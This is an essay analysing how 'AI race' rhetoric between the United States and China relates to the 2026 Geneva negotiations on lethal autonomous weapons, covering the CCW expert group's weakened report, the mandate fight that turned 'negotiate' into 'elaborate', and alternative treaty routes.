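In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it a fiction that the United States and China are racing towards an AI so powerful that whoever builds it first gains a lasting and decisive advantage. He warns that the story could become self-fulfilling, as he did in 2018 when he wrote about race rhetoric with Stephen Cave. A later paper with three colleagues, previewed in Transformer, traces how American companies spread the story.

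Transformer gives several reasons to doubt that China is racing to build AGI. The government's main blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan published in March 2026 commits China only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power in one project, which a state determined to build AGI would probably have to do. Its planners compare AI to electricity or the steam engine rather than to a nuclear weapon.

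The evidence on spending is less convincing. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion raised by Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, with the $13 billion that Microsoft has put into OpenAI, but Zhipu is a small firm. Alibaba, which says it wants to build AGI, promised in 2025 to spend about $50 billion on computing and AI over three years. American companies still spend far more, but part of the difference may be due to American export controls on chips, and that part would reflect China's capacity rather than its intentions. Public plans are also a poor guide to secret programmes.

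Other Americans see China as a determined military competitor, and Dodge and Hochberg think it would sign a treaty only to cheat on it. They can cite the parade, Xi's orders and the 2017 plan, which joined civilian and military research. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument doesn't really rebut this view, because it is about AGI. China could treat general-purpose AI like electricity and still want the best drone swarms in Asia.

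On the evidence so far, both are probably right about their own subject. China is competing hard in military AI, but there is little sign of a state-led race to superintelligence. The American narrative combines the two. If Washington dismisses China's caution about AGI because China is building drones, it will conclude that it can't bargain with China on either. An agreement on autonomous weapons depends on the military competition, which is real whether or not there is a race to superintelligence.

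### Who benefits from the narrative

Companies had their own reasons to promote the idea of an AI race. The day after Trump's inauguration, the chief executive of Scale AI, a supplier to the Pentagon, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America "must win the AI war". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Action Plan, to support proposals as different as faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules. According to *The New Yorker*, Sam Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions from the government. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

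Transformer has interests too, which it discloses. Its main funder also paid for two of the research centres that Transformer says shaped the Biden administration's view of China.

The AI race narrative has supported very different policies. Biden's officials wanted to stop China from reaching AGI first, so they cut off its supply of advanced chips. Some of Trump's advisers define winning as having the world run on American technology, so they prefer to sell China chips. Since the narrative can justify both blocking and allowing these sales, it doesn't determine policy by itself. It may mostly serve to justify what an administration already wanted to do. Neither version leaves much room for a limit that both countries accept.

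### Testing "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Gilad Abiri, a law professor in China, argues that talk of an AI race weakens domestic rules and reduces international agreements to statements of principle. He describes the underlying bargain as a "Regulation Sacrifice," in which governments give up safety rules now for a lead they can later use to set terms. If every country does this, all of them end up less safe.

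Much of his evidence consists of quotations, which prove that people use the argument but not that it determines policy. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all asked the White House to remove obstacles to AI, citing competition.

Arguments about racing China have had mixed results. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety. In 2025 the House voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters said China would win otherwise, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. In California, opponents of a 2024 bill on safety testing warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed it, mainly on the ground that it judged models by size rather than risk, and signed a milder law a year later. In the Senate committee's draft on autonomous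 weapons, lawmakers who want to compete with China also wrote rules.

China only partly fits the theory. In 2023 its regulators dropped a plan to license every generative AI service in advance, apparently to help the industry, but they kept security assessments and strict content controls. Abiri admits that the evidence about motives is circumstantial because China makes its decisions in private.

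Abiri also argues that the sacrifice is pointless because leads don't last. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Those figures are for general-purpose models and are weak evidence of who has better drones. A shrinking gap could also have the opposite effect from the one he wants if nearly level competitors cut precautions, as Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts.

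His claim about international rules has some support from the Chinese side. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, was at a conference in Shanghai when the American plan appeared. A Chinese participant told the group that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is one secondhand remark, but it suggests that the narrative could do harm even if it changes no weapons, by discrediting the people in the rival country who would have to argue for an agreement.

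### Three summits on military AI

A series of summits on responsible military AI roughly shows how willing governments are to sign even non-binding statements. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, more than 50 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action". This was separate from the Political Declaration that the United States published at the same meeting. In Seoul in September 2024, more than 60 governments, including the United States but not China, endorsed a somewhat more detailed "blueprint". In A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed at first, and neither the United States nor China did.

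The text in A Coruña was undemanding. It affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and called for clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to restrict themselves while their adversaries went ahead, and he mentioned how fast Russia and China were moving. His reasoning is almost exactly the race argument, but the Netherlands still signed the text.

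Delegates also told Reuters that some governments hesitated to sign joint statements because relations between the United States and its European allies were strained and their future was uncertain. This reason is unrelated to China, and it could help to explain why 50 governments did not sign, most of which are not competing in any AI race. The American refusal also fits the Trump administration's wider dislike of international commitments on AI. A year earlier, it had declined to sign the declaration of a civilian AI summit in Paris, which China signed.

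U.S.-China rivalry alone doesn't easily explain the timing either. China endorsed the first statement when relations were already bad, four months after the United States had imposed its broadest controls on chip exports. It declined to endorse the second while the Biden administration was still signing such texts.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but issued no joint statement. Six months later, in Lima, the two countries promised to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. After Trump returned to the presidency, trade dominated the agenda. When he met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, the Chinese account listed AI as a subject on which the two countries could cooperate, along with others such as telephone fraud and infectious diseases.

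In 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Bessent had just written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. Someone who holds that view can still negotiate, as Nixon did, but would find it hard to accept a standard the two countries had written jointly.

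In Lima in November 2024, the US and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is still the only limit on military AI that presidents of the two countries are known to have agreed. Autonomous weapons are harder to limit because both armies are buying drones that software could make autonomous.

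## The decisions in Geneva in 2026

Any of the CCW's 128 parties can block a decision in Geneva, whereas the limit agreed in Lima needed only the American and Chinese presidents. The parties had two decisions to make in 2026. The expert group had to finish its report before its mandate ran out at the end of the year, and the Review Conference in November had to decide what came next. In March the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that states would realistically miss the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a treaty, ThePrint reported.

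### What the expert group agreed and what it cut

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) presented it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The report describes the weapons, affirms that humanitarian law applies to them, and recognises that complying with the law requires "control and human judgment". It also lists measures to reduce risk and keeps responsibility with people. States had argued about definitions from the beginning, so agreeing on a description was an achievement.

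Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on late changes that weakened widely supported provisions. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Ireland, Norway and Brazil listed what they had wanted but not got, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Report adopted in September |
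|---|---|---|
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | In the chair's text of 5 June | Removed |
| Ethics | A role for ethical considerations | Removed |
| Changes to a weapon's mission or targets | A person would authorise any material change | Left out |
| Legal review after a weapon is modified | Included | Removed |
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | No express prohibition |
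| Scope | International law in general, with references to design and development | Humanitarian law only, without those references |

Reaching Critical Will recorded participants in January complaining that the text no longer mentioned predictability, reliability and traceability, and asking for the words back. The chair had restored them by June, but they were gone again in September. Brazil said that every earlier version had mentioned them, which isn't quite right.

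Some of these cuts would matter on the battlefield. Suppose an army sends a loitering munition to look for tanks, and its software, finding none, starts to treat lorries as targets. The rule Norway wanted would have required a person to authorise the change. The final report mentions only a general need for control and human judgment, which a government could say it had met when the commander launched the munition. The report also does not specifically call for lawyers to review the weapon again if a software update changes which vehicles it recognises.

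The delegates disagreed about why so much was missing. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for proposing fundamental changes at the last minute. Norway said several measures had not been mature enough in time, and the United States said the group had needed longer to settle when a modified weapon should be reviewed. Human Rights Watch does not specify which government asked for which cut. The Pentagon adopted reliability and traceability among its own ethical principles for AI in 2020. If the United States did want those words removed, it was very likely objecting to an international text that held it to these principles rather than to the principles themselves.

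Before the cuts, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) said in a working paper for the session that the draft captured much of the group's discussions and fulfilled its mandate, but that a treaty would need several more elements. After the cuts, it called the lack of specific guidance for developers and users a missed opportunity. It still considered the report, together with the earlier drafts, a sufficient basis for negotiations, and so did most supporters of a treaty. They hoped to recover in negotiations what they had lost in September, although the states that had insisted on the cuts would also take part.

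### What governments wanted next

According to Human Rights Watch, 70 of the convention's parties supported negotiations by September, four more than a month earlier. At the preparatory meeting, Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, the Philippines and South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate. The Red Cross representative said that the old mandate was complete and that the only sensible step left was to create the instrument whose elements the group had listed.

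Russia welcomed the report but wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions". It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and said each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States asked for a mandate of several years, with more meetings and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also proposed that states voluntarily share how they apply the law to these weapons, which it said would inform "the elaboration of an instrument". India wanted more time for deliberation, warned against stigmatising new technology and said states face "different security realities". Israel was ready to continue the discussion.

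Several governments stood between these positions. France could accept negotiations but would settle for any mandate that could win consensus. Singapore said a binding treaty would be premature and hardly effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed out. China spoke only briefly. It supported the "continuous development of rules" and a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not say what the mandate should contain.

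On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on these weapons. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. According to Stop Killer Robots, the committee had voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, a year earlier for a weaker text that mentioned negotiations only as a future prospect. Support therefore did not fall when the committee made its request more direct. However, the resolution called for an "instrument" without naming a treaty, so a government that preferred a voluntary code could also vote for it.

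A bloc of seven states led the push for a binding protocol, according to *Jurist*: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Three plans for the next mandate were circulating by the time of the conference. A cross-regional group of seven had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the responsible committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to *The Science Diplomat*.

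### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked its agenda in a dispute over observers, who attend without a vote. Russia had used the same tactic in 2024, when it refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the parties restricted observers. That year's meeting therefore took place informally (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society*, 2024).

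Support for binding rules was nevertheless growing. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the total halfway through the week. According to Jurist, that total includes states that were only open to negotiating an instrument. Most states that spoke in favor of negotiations backed the Peruvian timetable, while about a dozen preferred the one-year plan.

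The fullest account of what happened next is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article that is openly sympathetic to a treaty and relies partly on talk in the corridors. By Thursday evening, the main parts of Peru's proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that diplomats have not agreed on. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". Another passage suggested that the result would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

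On Friday afternoon a new proposal appeared for a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain, since the CCW is already a framework convention. Over the following hours the supporters of a treaty gave way step by step. The description of what states would produce changed as follows:

1. a "framework protocol";
2. a "protocol";
3. an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol";
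4. an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements";
5. at about 2:00 on Saturday, simply "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which states would "negotiate, by consensus".

Russia still objected, reportedly to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing negotiations of any kind. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

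The expert group's new task is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". It will meet in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties will make that choice only after the drafting is finished.

### How much the new mandate changes

The Swiss foreign ministry and Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Ziegler, a Swiss professor of international law, described the result as a minimal consensus.

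The earlier mandates give some support to the Swiss view. In 2021 the parties told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022), and in 2023 they asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The 2026 mandate uses the verb "elaborate" again, but the group now has to draft the complete text of an instrument.

The verb also matters less than the argument over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a proposal sponsored by Russia itself to set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty. Talks can also produce a binding agreement without settling its legal status in advance. In 2002 the CCW's parties agreed to negotiate "an instrument" on unexploded munitions left behind by wars, and a year later they adopted a binding protocol. In both cases, though, the governments that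 mattered wanted a result or were willing to accept one.

The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" is more serious. If those words had stayed in the mandate, a text consisting only of advice would not have fulfilled it. Without them, the group could spend two years writing a guide to existing law and still meet its mandate to elaborate an instrument. This is close to what the United States wanted in September, when it asked for the group to go on "elaborating and clarifying" how the law applies. Even if the group writes something stronger, any party can block the text, the recommendation on its legal status or its final adoption.

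Supporters of a treaty also had a veto. Stop Killer Robots had urged them to reject any mandate that left the outcome unspecified, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources", but none of them blocked the weak text. If one had, the expert group might have lapsed, and Russia, the United States, India and Israel would have lost the forum they all say they prefer. Threatening a veto might have won some concessions, but it might also have ended a decade of work with nothing, which probably seemed worse to governments that had just called the September report a foundation.

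### Four explanations compared

Race narratives are one possible reason for this outcome. Another is the much older belief that existing law is enough. The consensus rule and the current wars could also explain it. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | When resistance should appear or grow | United States and Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
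| Race narratives | After 2017, and more strongly in Washington from 2025 | The United States firmer, as a leading contestant | As firm as the United States |
| Belief that existing law is enough | From the start of the talks | Alike, as long as both believe it | Apart, because it has proposed a new ban since 2018 |
| Consensus rule | Deadlock whenever any party objects | One objector is enough | Free to stay quiet while others object |
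| Current wars | After 2022 | Russia firmer | More flexible, because it is not at war |

The timing suggests that neither race narratives nor the wars were the original cause. The previous Review Conference, in December 2021, also failed after American and Russian opposition, as Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* reported at the time. That was two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and more than three years before winning the AI race became official American policy. The legal objection is even older. The United States wanted a non-binding code of conduct in 2021 and a non-binding agreement in 2026, so its aim in Geneva hardly changed between two very different administrations.

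The United States did change its vote in New York, from support in 2023 and 2024 to opposition in 2025 and 2026. The timing is consistent with the race narrative being responsible, but the United States also turned against UN texts in general at that time. The race narrative could explain at most its votes on AI, such as those reported in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

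A race for AI also doesn't easily explain why Washington and Moscow took similar positions. Russia is hardly a contender to lead the field, yet it held out longest during the last night. Israel, another opponent, isn't in the race either. All three are large arms producers, and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) identifies this as what the main objectors have in common. A state that makes and uses such weapons has a reason to prefer existing law whether or not it believes in a race.

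Russia's persistent refusal to accept the word "negotiate" may also have meant that the United States did not have to decide whether to block it alone. The American proposal for a non-binding agreement suggests that Washington would at least have resisted any mention of a protocol.

The wars partly explain why Russia and Israel were so firm. In September Russia repeated its wartime argument that the weapons had "big advantages" and could reduce harm. But Ukraine depends on drones at least as much as Russia does, and it was not among the five states that voted against negotiations in October. A government whose army wants autonomous weapons won't necessarily oppose rules on them, particularly if it also wants the support of countries that favour rules.

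China's behaviour fits the race explanation worst. If governments rejected limits because they believed that one country would win and the others lose, the two main contestants should have behaved alike. Yet China did not vote against the October resolution, and news reports of the conference do not list it among the main objectors. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the ban China has proposed would require it to give up almost nothing, and the consensus rule lets it appear flexible while others block an agreement. China spoke only briefly in September and did not commit to a position on negotiations. It would have to reveal what it is prepared to give up only if Russia and the United States had accepted a text.

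The consensus rule allowed a few states to defeat about a hundred, but it doesn't explain why those few objected, since the parties adopted the protocols on blinding lasers and unexploded munitions under the same practice. The rule does help to explain why the objectors are so attached to the CCW. A government that wants no new law has good reason to prefer the one forum in which it cannot be outvoted, and Russia said in September that discussing the weapons anywhere else would be "counterproductive". But supporters of a treaty, such as South Africa, also defended the CCW, because it includes the major powers.

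No delegate who spoke at the preparatory meeting gave a national AI race as a reason for or against negotiations. The objectors cited existing law, the need for time and the value of consensus. In the same months, people who wanted binding rules did talk about a race. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* quotes the joint appeal of August 2026, in which António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric warned that "a race toward greater autonomy in weapons systems is already well underway". They gave this as a reason to act quickly, as the AI researchers had in 2015.

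However, diplomats speak from instructions, so their statements can't show whether officials in Washington or Moscow were thinking about losing an AI race when they wrote those instructions.

The narrative may also have kept the United States from softening its position. Support for a treaty grew a great deal after 2018, and some sceptical governments, such as India's, shifted, but the US position in Geneva stayed the same. That does not show whether the United States would have softened if its leaders had not come to see every rule on AI as a benefit to China.

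The legal objection and the consensus rule together are enough to explain the result in November. Both predate the talk of a national race, and they had already produced the same kind of result in 2021. The wars made compromise less attractive to two of the objectors. Race narratives may have done the same for the United States, but they are not needed to explain anything that happened in Geneva in 2026.

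### A protocol within the CCW

SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, had described the choice at the end of 2026 as whether to extend, adapt or replace the existing mechanisms, and the parties chose to extend them. The simplest route to a treaty is now for the expert group to write a strong text by 2028 and for the parties to adopt it as a sixth protocol. Such a protocol could include Russia, the United States and China, but only if none of them blocked it. Unless the war in Ukraine ends or governments change their minds for some other reason, a binding protocol with real restrictions seems unlikely by 2028. A non-binding text is much more likely, and it could still be useful if it set specific limits on area, time and targets that armies were willing to follow.

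The convention also has a procedure that initially avoids the veto. Under Article 8, any party can propose a protocol, and the UN Secretary-General asks all the parties for their views. If a majority agrees, he must convene a conference open to every state. Stop Killer Robots puts the threshold at 65 parties, and 70 supported negotiations in September. Panama raised the idea at the preparatory meeting, citing a working paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore that lists it among the options.

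Some of the 70 might refuse to take part if that meant forcing negotiations on Russia and the United States. Objectors could also regain their veto at the end. The convention says that such a conference adopts protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus in 1980, and objectors would surely insist that this requires consensus again. An Article 8 conference could therefore produce a complete treaty text and then fail to adopt it, though a finished text with broad support would be easier to take to another forum than the cut-down report of September.

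### The General Assembly

States have taken a blocked treaty to the UN General Assembly in New York before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented a UN conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. A few days later the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. Russia and China abstained, and China joined the treaty in 2020, but Russia has not. The United States voted in favour and signed the treaty but never ratified it, and the first Trump administration renounced the signature.

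The General Assembly would have the votes to hold its own conference on autonomous weapons if all 163 states that supported the October resolution backed the idea, but they probably would not. The resolution asked the CCW to negotiate, and several governments voted for earlier resolutions on the understanding that the work would stay in Geneva. At the preparatory meeting, South Africa, South Korea and India all warned against dividing the work between forums. The failure in November may have changed some governments' minds. Belgium had said beforehand that a conference without a treaty mandate would "significantly weaken" confidence in the CCW.

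A negotiation in New York would include countries that never joined the CCW, and it could cover more than humanitarian law. Supporters could try to restore the points on ethics and on human rights outside war that the expert group dropped, such as police use of autonomous weapons. But each addition would give hesitant governments another reason not to take part.

### A treaty among willing states

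A smaller group could also negotiate alone, as states did over landmines, and this would be the quickest way to get a strict text. Løvold concludes that governments serious about protecting people from these weapons will now have to leave the CCW, and the seven states that led the push for a protocol are the obvious ones to start. They are also among the states with the least to lose, since none of them borders Russia and Panama has no army.

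Singapore's objection, that a treaty without the capable states would hardly be effective, is strong but incomplete. Such a treaty would bind its members' armies, some of which will otherwise buy autonomous weapons in the next decade. Manufacturers that wanted to sell to those armies would have to offer versions with the required limits. Members that fight alongside the United States would have to ask how its munitions were set before joining an operation. Members could also test sealed records of launch settings on one another, so that a later, wider treaty could use a verification method that had already been tried.

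The treaty might put some pressure on states that stayed out, but probably less than the landmine ban did. Armies had other ways to defend a field without landmines, but they have fewer substitutes for a drone that needs no operator in a war with heavy jamming and too few pilots. The pressure would also be weaker if outsiders could seldom prove that software had chosen a target. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be most likely to create a stigma, because the public can understand it without knowing how the software works, and the main armies are not yet known to depend on such weapons.

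Poland and the Baltic states, by contrast, have just left the landmine treaty and have no reason to join another agreement that Russia has not accepted. A treaty among willing states would therefore begin with countries that face little danger of invasion, and would have the least effect where autonomous weapons are most likely to be used. Its sponsors could reduce this problem by allowing autonomous defences against vehicles and missiles and concentrating on weapons that target people. They don't have to wait until 2028 to start drafting, because the CCW's new mandate does not prevent CCW parties from negotiating elsewhere at the same time.
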